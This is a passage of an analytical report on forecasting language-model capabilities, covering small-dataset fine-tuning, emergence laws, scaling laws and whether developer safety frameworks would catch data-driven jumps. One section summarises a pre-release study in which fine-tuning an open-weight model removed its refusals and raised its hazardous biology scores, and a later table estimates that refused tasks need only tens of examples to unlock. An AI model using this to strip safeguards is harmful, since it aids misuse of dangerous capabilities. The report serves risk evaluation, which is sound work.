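On AIME, the difference between 1,000 selected examples and all 59,000 is a single problem.

The researchers raised the AIME score further, to 56.7%, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise have stopped thinking. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that models show a similar relationship between thinking time and accuracy even without fine-tuning on such examples, mainly because cutting their thinking short makes them worse. That relationship is not evidence of what the 1,000 examples taught. This criticism doesn't affect the rise from 26.7% to 50.0%, which came before the "Wait" step.

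In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems and reported a rise from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024. The two teams' starting scores for the same model differ by ten points. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues normally used one, and scores on a 30-problem test are noisy. Both gains are large, but their exact size is uncertain.

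More data can even hurt performance. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples from a standard math collection, its AIME score fell to 6.5%, which they attribute to poorly chosen solutions. In a separate comparison on 500 problems, training on the best-written solutions led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the worst-written ones.

### Whether the models already had the ability

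The researchers think these examples did not create the ability to reason, because pretraining had already included a great deal of similar material. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability was already present and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues make this their central hypothesis, noting that Llama 2's entire training set was 1.8 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone.

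An automated grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in the *s1* dataset as correct, which is good evidence for this view. So many wrong answers should have been a serious problem if the model had been learning mathematical facts from the examples, but they matter less if it was mainly learning to work through a problem at length and check its steps.

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned an older Qwen model on the same 817 examples. It had the same design and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining data was weaker in math and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. The two models' training may have differed in other ways too, but model size cannot explain the gap in scores.

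The studies are no less important for forecasting despite this objection, because they show that a model's published score can be far below what it could reach after less than half an hour of training. The objection does mean that they don't show 1,000 examples can teach a model a new subject.

A thousand examples did not bring out the full ability, however. Another model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples. The small datasets also took effort to design. Ye and colleagues selected their 817 problems from tens of millions, and both teams relied on stronger models to write solutions. This would be harder to copy in a field with no stronger model or willing expert.

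### Partial groundwork

Nobody outside the company knows exactly what data Qwen2.5 was pretrained on, so these studies can't show how much relevant pretraining a model needs before a small dataset is enough. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of the training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems, then applied reinforcement learning with about 200,000 more problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations needed to solve it, and they could present the same calculation as a problem about zoo animals, schools or film festivals.

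The main measure was pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of a model's 128 attempts gets every step right. A model can improve on single attempts by more reliably solving problems it could already solve sometimes, so a higher pass@128 is better evidence that it can solve problems it previously couldn't.

In one experiment, the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy on problems in this range but did not raise pass@128. It raised pass@128 on harder problems when it used training problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could already solve occasionally. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little because the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

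The researchers then varied how many of the pretraining problems were near the top of the original range. Reinforcement learning helped most when these made up 20% of the data, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It helped less when pretraining included almost none of them or covered them thoroughly. Models with more of the difficult problems in pretraining did better both before and after reinforcement learning, so a small gain can come from a model that was already strong.

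Another experiment tests rare data more directly. During pretraining, models learned to solve zoo problems of every difficulty but saw only the simplest school problems, which had two operations. When school problems made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve harder ones. At 1%, or roughly 100 million tokens, the model learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations.

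The share needed can depend on what the rare material contains, so the 1% figure is not a general threshold. When the school problems in pretraining covered every difficulty, a 0.1% share was enough, and the models improved on school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

Even when pretraining had covered the basics, the amount of later training data mattered. When pretraining included 1% of the simplest school problems, about 2,000 school problems during reinforcement learning had little effect, while about 20,000 raised pass@128 by more than 76 points. A thousand examples, the number that worked for *s1*, would probably not have been enough here. The models were tiny by current standards and were trained on only one kind of math, so these numbers should not be applied directly to a commercial model.

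Mid-training can help prepare a model for later training. Zhang and colleagues found that, with total compute held constant, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

### Predicting the result from the base model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements to take before any further training. One is how often the model produces a complete, correct solution when it gets many attempts. The other is how reliably it performs each step of the solution when someone tells it which step to do and supplies what it needs. For a problem x whose solution has several steps, the second measure is

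c(x) = the smallest qⱼ

where qⱼ is the model's success rate on step j. The lowest rate counts because one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution. If a model translates Sorbian ingredients correctly 95% of the time and cooking verbs 90% of the time, but quantities only 10% of the time, its score is 10%.

If a model does well on both the separate steps and the whole task, further training should mostly make it succeed more often at what it can already do. If it can do every step but almost never completes the task, it needs practice in combining them. If it does poorly on both, it probably lacks something it needs to be taught. A model that often completes the task but fails the separate steps may be using another method or remembering the answers, or the tests of the steps may be faulty.

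Qu tried this on three small models with a puzzle about five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. For example, 52814 becomes 28145 after the move, then 58145 after the addition. The models had to carry out two to four operations in sequence, including both kinds. The table shows percent accuracy on a single attempt before and after identical reinforcement learning.

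| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving only, then 100 mixed sequences | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving only, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
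| Both, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

The same 100 examples helped every model that could already do both operations and none that lacked one. This small-scale result clearly shows the difference between an unpracticed ability and a missing one. It also shows that being able to do each step is not always enough, because two of the three models could do both operations almost perfectly and still learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they were trained on some mixed sequences.

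Gemma is the exception. It failed all 9,600 attempts at the 150 test problems before reinforcement learning, which then raised its accuracy to 47.6%. Qu later found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six exactly once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000, and at that rate 9,600 attempts would more likely than not produce no successes.

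Testing steps separately can also mislead. Models trained only on moving digits and then on 300 mixed sequences still scored close to zero on adding three by itself, although they sometimes added three correctly within a sequence. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that testing the steps is better than counting complete solutions. It is also unclear whether the framework works for real tasks, where a solution can often be divided into steps in several ways.

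### When the knowledge is missing

Fine-tuning can supply missing knowledge only if the dataset contains it. The *LIMO* examples total at most 13.4 million tokens, based on the limit of 16,384 tokens per example. Biology papers totaling more than 22 times as many tokens only partly restored O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

A downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, as Tse and colleagues write, but can still teach it or put the relevant facts in the prompt. The amount of data needed also depends on how much the model has to learn. One unknown rule, like the addition in the digit puzzle, may take a few hundred examples, while a language or a branch of biology contains thousands of separate facts.

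### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't prevent others from fine-tuning it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained versions of the model to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release them.

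The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, the ability to find errors in experimental procedures, and long questions about biological threats. The cybersecurity tests used puzzles from hacking competitions and simulated computer networks.

Further training brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. On the long biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from web browsing, although the model also got somewhat better at biology itself.

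The fine-tuned model did not reach the expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, an earlier closed-weight OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, though the two scored about the same on a set from the nonprofit SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "High" capability level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

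Cybersecurity training did little to improve the model's performance. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and without hints the model completed none of the simulated network tasks. It had never refused these tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon, and it had already been trained extensively to use tools.

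This result shows that occasional successes can be a misleading sign that further training will help. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles given 367 attempts at each. By Qu's reasoning, further training might have made those successes much more frequent, but it made little difference. Earlier training may have already captured most of the easy gains, as in the arithmetic experiments where pretraining had covered the problems thoroughly. The training set was also small, at 264 puzzles.

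Wallace and colleagues also looked at the effect of pretraining data. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had not had its biology data reduced in this way, so the halving apparently made little difference. This comparison of two different models is weak evidence about the effect of removing a subject completely, and the researchers acknowledge that more pretraining on the filtered documents might have produced further gains.

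The study gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since a better dataset or better tools might have worked where the ones used did not. It also covers only one model, from 2025, and its weak cybersecurity results provide little evidence about newer models.

There seems to be no comparable study from 2026. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release, as far as its authors knew. Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behavior rigorously.

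### What to check before fine-tuning

The table gives a test, based on these results, that someone could apply to a model before fine-tuning it. The amounts are rough guides from the experiments above, not established thresholds.

| Observation | Likely situation | Data likely to be needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines the task but does equally difficult, permitted tasks in the same subject | Refused | Perhaps tens of examples |
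| It sometimes completes the task correctly, and its reasoning is valid | Unpracticed | Hundreds to thousands of well-chosen examples |
| It can do every step, or can finish a solution that someone else has started, but never completes the task alone | Unpracticed, with difficulty combining steps | Hundreds to tens of thousands of examples that combine the steps |
| It lacks the facts however the question is put, but succeeds when the prompt supplies them | Missing knowledge | Often many millions of tokens on the subject |
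| It fails at a step even with clear instructions and all the facts | Missing skill | A few hundred examples for a simple rule, otherwise unknown |

For the Sorbian recipe, an evaluator would read the model's replies to see whether it was refusing, then ask it to translate a similar recipe from another language. If the model tried to translate the Sorbian recipe and failed, the evaluator would let it try many times, test it on single words and short sentences, and give it the first half of a translation to continue. If the model failed all of these tests but translated well with a dictionary in the prompt, it would probably need to learn vocabulary, and a thousand examples would not be enough.

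More than one row can apply. For example, a model may both refuse a task and lack the knowledge for it, so the evaluator should repeat the other checks on a version that does not refuse, if the developer has one. It also helps to know how much training the model has already had on similar tasks, because after extensive training, even frequent partial successes may not lead to much further improvement.

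A few valid solutions prove that the model can sometimes do the task. Gemma's results on the digit puzzle show that a model may have the ability even if it has failed thousands of times.

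## Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning smaller models

If fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model does not yet show, it may also help predict when larger models will show that ability without fine-tuning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for predicting the point at which models start to score above chance on a test, using only models that still score at about chance. Extrapolating from those models' scores doesn't help, because the scores are all about the same.

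### How the method works

The researchers start with checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at intervals during pretraining. Later checkpoints have a lower pretraining loss, so the researchers can use them in place of better models instead of training several models from scratch. This works because models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on these tests, even after fine-tuning.

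They then fine-tune each checkpoint on examples of the task, and repeat this with smaller and smaller sets of examples, often down to a few hundred. With more examples, scores begin to rise at an earlier checkpoint. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same kind of shift on MMLU. For a given amount of fine-tuning data, the score follows

Perf = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing and A is how steeply the score climbs. E is the loss at which the climb begins, often called the elbow. While L is above E, the middle term is zero and the score stays at B.

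A second formula, the emergence law, describes how the elbow moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit the constants in both formulas to all the scores at once. They give the smallest datasets the most weight because these are closest to the case they want to predict. They then forecast the loss at which a model should begin to show the ability from a prompt alone by setting D to the number of worked examples in a few-shot prompt.

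Suppose that k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.80, with natural logarithms. Each test question has four options, so B is 25%, and A is 100 points per unit of loss. These values are invented for illustration.

| Examples (D) | Loss at which scores start to rise (E) | Score of a model with a loss of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.26 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.03 | 28% |
| 8, in a prompt | 1.90 | 25% |

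The model with a loss of 2.0 shows the ability only after fine-tuning on more than about 55 examples. A forecaster whose best checkpoint had this loss could measure the first three elbows and use them to predict the fourth.

### The 2024 results

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance throughout. They then used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true elbow. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical.

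The table gives each forecast's error in nats, the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms. The researchers also left out the most advanced checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could predict. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 0.1 nats. The last column compares the compute of the first model that showed the ability with the compute of the best checkpoint used for the earliest successful forecast.

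| Test | All checkpoints | Without the last one | Without the last two | Without the last three | Without the last four | Longest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.076 | 0.664 | 2.308 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.110 | 0.044 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.165 | 2.217 | 1.039 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.102 | 0.616 | 0.581 | 1.9 times |

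Every forecast succeeded with all the checkpoints, but the method can fail badly when just one is left out. On CommonsenseQA, this raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985, and the 90% range around the forecast missed the true value by more than 0.8 nats. A forecaster with no larger models to check against might not have noticed the mistake. The choice of fine-tuning data can matter as much. When the forecast used only one random sample of CommonsenseQA examples, the error was 1.557 with one sample and 0.035 with another.

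An error of 0.1 nats also corresponds to a large difference in compute. Under the Chinchilla formula from the section on scale, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes roughly three to four times as much compute. This is only a rough guide because the formula's constants come from a different corpus, but a forecast could count as a success and still be off by almost as large a factor of compute as the method's longest lead.

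Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their lead is far smaller than OpenAI's thousandfold lead for GPT-4, although OpenAI was predicting an ability its smaller models already had to some degree. Van Adrichem and colleagues also achieved a thousandfold lead on GSM8K by using hints, even though the smaller models scored close to zero.

### Coding tests and a change of corpus

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder test, the programming problems in APPS. Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning moved the elbow here too. They predicted that the ability would most likely emerge at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion.

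They could not check this forecast. It applies only to a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2, and that data was reportedly not optimized for code. A model trained on more code might solve APPS problems at a much smaller size, so the 325 billion figure partly reflects how little useful code Llama 2 had seen.

Snell and colleagues also tested the effect of data more directly by comparing two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their training corpus. They measured both versions' loss on the same outside text and found that version 2 began to do well on MMLU at a higher loss than version 1. Their method predicted this order from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone, with errors well below 0.1 nats. A developer could use it to compare two corpora before paying for a large training run.

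In 2025, *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extended the method to SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real problems in software projects. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B raised success rates from 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted curve accounted for 95% of the variation for Llama and 99% for Qwen. The curve therefore describes the fine-tuned models well, but these results don't test whether it predicts a larger model's performance. A model that already solves 5% of the problems is also past the stage that is hardest to forecast.

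### Where the method gives no signal

Fine-tuning requires examples of the task. Snell and colleagues used the training sets that came with three of their tests. For MMLU, they fine-tuned on the test questions and measured accuracy on a separate validation set. There may be no such dataset for an ability that no model has yet shown, so someone would have to write the examples. One substitute is to track easier tasks that tend to improve before the hard one. Berti and colleagues describe a study that used several Chinese and English language tests in this way.

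The method also works poorly for rare facts. Suppose a test asks for the birthplaces of 1,000 little-known politicians, and these facts are below the threshold frequency for a model with 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 500 of the answers may teach the model those birthplaces, but not the others. Its score on the remaining questions stays close to zero however many examples it is trained on, so there is no elbow to extrapolate from. A model ten times larger might still know most of the answers.

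Fine-tuning can also raise a score without giving the model the ability. For example, a model that always gives the most common answer in the GSM8K training set gets 2.6% right. Snell and colleagues added an optional term to their formula to account for these gains.

They do not know why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It might reveal an ability that the model already has, or it might speed up a change that more pretraining would also have caused. Some of their experiments on MMLU suggest that very little in the model has to change. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that limits how the parameters can change, moved the elbow about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at its most restrictive setting. The elbow did not move when they trained a short stretch of artificial input without changing the parameters, or when they added more examples to the prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*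 (2025), a review of research on how models work internally, cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms.

The emergence law assumes that further pretraining will eventually produce the skills that fine-tuning produces. If a skill is almost absent from the pretraining corpus, small models may learn it from a few thousand fine-tuning examples while larger models trained on the same corpus never show it when prompted. The law would then predict a jump that does not happen.

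Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may help less when an ability, such as acting as an agent, combines many skills. They also warn that their results may not apply to models with a different architecture or kind of training. Baherwani and colleagues found that luck in training also affects the outcome. OpenLLaMA provides only one run at each size, so a single elbow does not show the range of possible outcomes.

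### Jumps with and without warning

Forecasters can also look for an early sign of a jump inside the model, but Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that some jumps have no such sign. They studied a network with a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token, and worked out mathematically which attention pattern the training data favors.

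In softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, each token divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens in the sequence. The theory describes the possible attention patterns as a landscape in which training settles at the lowest point. One valley corresponds to spreading attention evenly and another to attending to the previous token. The second valley deepens as training data grows, but the network stays in the first. At about 300 training sequences, the second valley becomes deeper than the first, and the best solution switches to it abruptly. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the network shows no observable sign of the switch beforehand.

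With linear attention, the attention weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, and the landscape changes differently. It starts with one valley, which flattens as data increases and then splits. While the valley is flat, the network's behavior fluctuates more than usual, which could serve as a warning. The network first learns to attend to everything equally and then shifts gradually toward copying, so an observer can follow its progress. In experiments with trained networks, the loss dropped abruptly with softmax attention and in stages with linear attention, as the theory predicted.

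A jump without warning signs may still be predictable by calculation. For softmax attention, the theory gives the amount of data at which the switch happens. It grows roughly as

P* ∝ L × (ln L)²

where P* is the number of training sequences and L is the length of each one. Measured transitions matched the full formula across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. So someone who knew the task and the data could have predicted the jump, even though someone who only watched the network could not. No such formula exists for a realistic ability in a large model. The theory covers one layer, one attention head and an artificial task, and Lavie and colleagues say that adding a second layer might change the kind of transition.

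Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found a reliable warning sign for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The sign is the formation of the attention head that looks at the previous token. In 30 small language models with identical settings, the order in which this head formed almost perfectly matched the order in which the models learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The head formed a median of 975 training steps before induction appeared, about 15% of the run. Across 80 runs with varied settings, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the head formed. This rule also held in all five test runs with settings Howe had not used before.

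The two results are compatible. The head that Howe uses as a warning sign does the same job as the copying pattern in Lavie and colleagues' theory, so one part of a mechanism could appear without warning and then be used to predict the next part. But researchers can only use it this way if they know in advance which parts an ability needs, and Howe limits the claim to small models and abilities whose parts are known. The warning also comes during the training run itself, whereas the emergence law is meant to predict a larger model's results before anyone trains it.

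Fine-tuning might forecast a jump even without a natural warning sign, since it changes the model instead of only measuring it. In Lavie and colleagues' theory, the jump depends on the amount of training data, so extra examples could make a small model jump. Neither study tested this.

### Counting facts in the training data

A developer can estimate which facts a model will know by searching the corpus before training begins. *Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues with model size in a forecasting formula.

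An earlier version of the same work, *Beyond Scaling* (2025), gives the details. It treats a fact as a link between a subject and an object, such as Nvidia and the city where it has its headquarters. A search of the corpus gives P(s), P(o) and P(s, o), the shares of paragraphs that contain the subject, the object and both. The researchers combine them as

I = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

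I is high when the two occur together often, and more often than chance would explain. The researchers argue that Apple's headquarters are harder for a model to recall than Nvidia's because the word "Apple" appears in so many other contexts. They take the logarithm of I, rescale it to a number m between 0 and 1, and adjust it for model size:

SMI = m^(1 + 1/Φ)

where Φ is the number of parameters in billions. A fact with m = 0.5 gets an SMI of 0.25 in a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.45 with 7 billion and 0.47 with 13 billion.

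To test the formula, the researchers trained three models with 1.6 billion to 13 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, for $560,000, and added an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. They tested the models on 12,468 facts, asking about each in 20 wordings. SMI accounted for 84% to 86% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 68% to 75% for a simple count of how often subject and object occur together. In the 2026 version, which covers 24 models, SMI accounts for more than 70% of the variation in models with over 1 billion parameters.

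These percentages make single facts seem more predictable than they are, because the earlier version calculated them after grouping facts with similar scores and averaging each group's accuracy. The typical error for a single fact was between 21 and 24 percentage points. Averaging also hides sudden learning, as it did in the older frequency studies.

The formula may also be a poor guide to much larger models. SMI can never exceed m, however large the model, so going far beyond 13 billion parameters barely changes it. But the threshold frequency that Gu and colleagues measured keeps falling as models grow. Jiang and colleagues report evidence of an upper limit on what pretraining alone can make a model remember, but the earlier version's formula has a limit built in, so its good fit is weak evidence that one exists.

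The main practical obstacle is that outsiders usually cannot get the training corpus. Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate the counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a public collection of web text. A large developer can easily run the search itself, which took 600 processors about a week for 2.3 billion paragraphs.

If the corpus is open, a search can also show whether a fact is missing from it or present but not learned. *NanoKnow* (2026) sorts questions by whether their answers appear in the training data of nanochat, a family of small open models. On one set of questions, giving a model a passage from its training data that contained the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest size and 1.9 for the largest, so the models had not learned all the facts in their training data.

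### Scaling laws across model families

Forecasters without access to a corpus or checkpoints can use published test scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families. Three summary measures, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation. Their method links compute to these measures, and the measures to a harder test:

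S = θ × log C + ν

score = σ(β·S + α)

S is the set of summary measures, C is pretraining compute and σ is an S-shaped curve. The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some families get more ability from the same compute. β and α are the same for every family, so data from all of them can be used to fit one curve.

A single family may have only three to five models, and with so few points, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. To test their method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on four tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they used 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B. Most of the weaker models did poorly, but the predictions were often accurate and much better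 than those based on compute alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results.

The method still needs a few models that score slightly above chance, because without them forecasters can't tell where the curve begins to rise. The emergence law is meant for the earlier stage, when every model scores at chance.

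Ruan and colleagues' method can reflect differences in training data only if those differences affect scores on the standard tests. Microsoft's Phi models, which trained on synthetic data, got unusually high scores for their compute. Phi models and models trained mainly on code also needed less compute than other families before they began to benefit from writing out their reasoning. But if a developer adds text on a narrow subject that the standard tests do not cover, the summary measures, and therefore the forecast, may hardly change.

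*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the method uses the same conversion from compute to ability for every model in a family. That conversion would be wrong for a family whose later models trained on a different mixture. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a related method that can make predictions for a new family only if a smaller model from that family is available.

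### Which method suits which kind of scarcity

The table applies these results to the three kinds of rare material. No study has compared the methods on the same jump, so the entries are partly inference.

| Method | Rare format | Rare fact | Rare skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning smaller models | Good, because a modest number of examples can supply the missing practice | Poor, because examples about other facts do not help | Good if the model has most of what the skill requires |
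| Counting in the corpus | Possible if the format is easy to search for | Good for groups of facts, weaker for single ones | Poor, because a skill has no fixed wording to count |
| Scaling laws across families | Partial, because extra practice also raises standard test scores | Poor for narrow subjects | Good if the skill follows general ability, poor if it depends on unusual data |

A forecaster inside a company could combine fine-tuning with a corpus search. If small models stay at chance after fine-tuning, the search could help show whether rare content is the cause. If the relevant facts are in the corpus but infrequent, a larger model might learn them, so the small models' results should not be reassuring. If the facts are absent, a larger model trained on the same corpus is unlikely to learn them, but the forecaster should revise the forecast as soon as the developer changes the data.

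## What this means for predicting dangerous capabilities

A developer can make text on a hazardous subject ten times as common in its training mixture without changing the number of parameters or tokens. Based on Gu and colleagues' measurements, this could help a new model learn rare facts as much as making it six to seven times larger would. Training a model that much larger would take around 40 to 50 times the compute, since developers usually increase parameters and tokens together.

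Those figures come from small models and invented biographies, so forecasters can't use them to estimate a real danger. A forecaster who looks only at compute will miss the change.

Synthetic data makes dangerous capabilities even harder to predict. A developer can use an existing model to rewrite a few rare documents in thousands of ways, and the compute used for this does not count toward the new model's pretraining compute. A change that produces a dangerous capability may not even be aimed at the hazardous subject, as was the case with Claude Mythos Preview's security skills.

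CSET lists new datasets and new training and prompting techniques among the reasons that forecasts of language models go wrong. It also points out that nobody can predict a capability they did not think to measure. In a forecasting competition run by UC Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, researchers in 2021 greatly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks a year later. Their next forecasts were much more accurate.

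People outside the developer are least able to foresee a jump caused by data. The developer can search its training data and compare models from before and after a change in the data mixture, but outsiders usually see only the finished model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular Risk Reports on its models but allows the public versions to omit technical details of training methods. Outside reviewers may receive a fuller copy. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits important information, or if a trust that helps oversee the company requests a review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

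### What prompts a developer to test a model

Safety frameworks are company policies that say when a developer will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Early frameworks relied heavily on compute and elapsed time to decide when to test. Anthropic's October 2024 framework required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after pretraining. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

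The compute rule may or may not catch a jump caused by data, depending on how the developer measures efficiency. If it uses average loss on general text, a change in one rare subject will barely affect the result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 64,000 practice questions moved the point of emergence on MMLU as far as a 23-fold increase in compute, which is more than two of Anthropic's fourfold steps. The time rule would eventually catch such a jump, but perhaps months after it happened.

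Anthropic has since dropped the fixed multiple. Version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when the company releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analyzed. The second requirement is better suited to jumps caused by data, because it depends on what the model can do rather than how the developer trained it.

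Two gaps remain. First, a model that is no better overall but much better at one hazardous subject might not count as significantly more capable. In that case, the first Risk Report to cover it could come about seven months after its release, because each report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic also publishes test results for new models in a system card, so the delay would affect the fuller analysis more than the tests. Second, the rule for unreleased models does not mention biological weapons. It requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

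OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release and major changes in how people can use existing models, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the parameters. It also covers minor updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This last rule is partly circular because the company has to notice the increase before the rule applies, and a jump in a rare skill is easy to miss without testing for it. A footnote adds that a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" danger level will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. New fine-tuning data on a hazardous subject should count as such a reason.

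OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses its legal obligations, depends on the compute thresholds in laws, unlike its Preparedness Framework. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The largest protein model in the filtering study by Maiwald and colleagues took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of California's threshold. A compute threshold would miss a small, specialized model however hazardous its training data was.

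| Framework | What prompts an assessment | Would it catch a jump caused by data? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 (replaced) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of later improvements | Not reliably through compute, but within about six months through elapsed time |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (first version) | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Much the same, with a shorter delay |
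| Anthropic, 2026 | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable model | Yes if the model is better overall, perhaps late if only one skill has changed |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A frontier release, a major change in access, or an update with unexpected gains | Yes for a new frontier model, less reliably for a minor update |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Deployment of a model above a legal compute threshold | Only if the model is large enough |

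None of the triggers in the table is a change to the training data itself, but adding one would be fairly simple. A developer could test a model before and after mid-training, and repeat the tests whenever the share of text on a hazardous subject rises by more than a set factor. The developer could also fine-tune smaller models on the new data before the main run, as the emergence law suggests.

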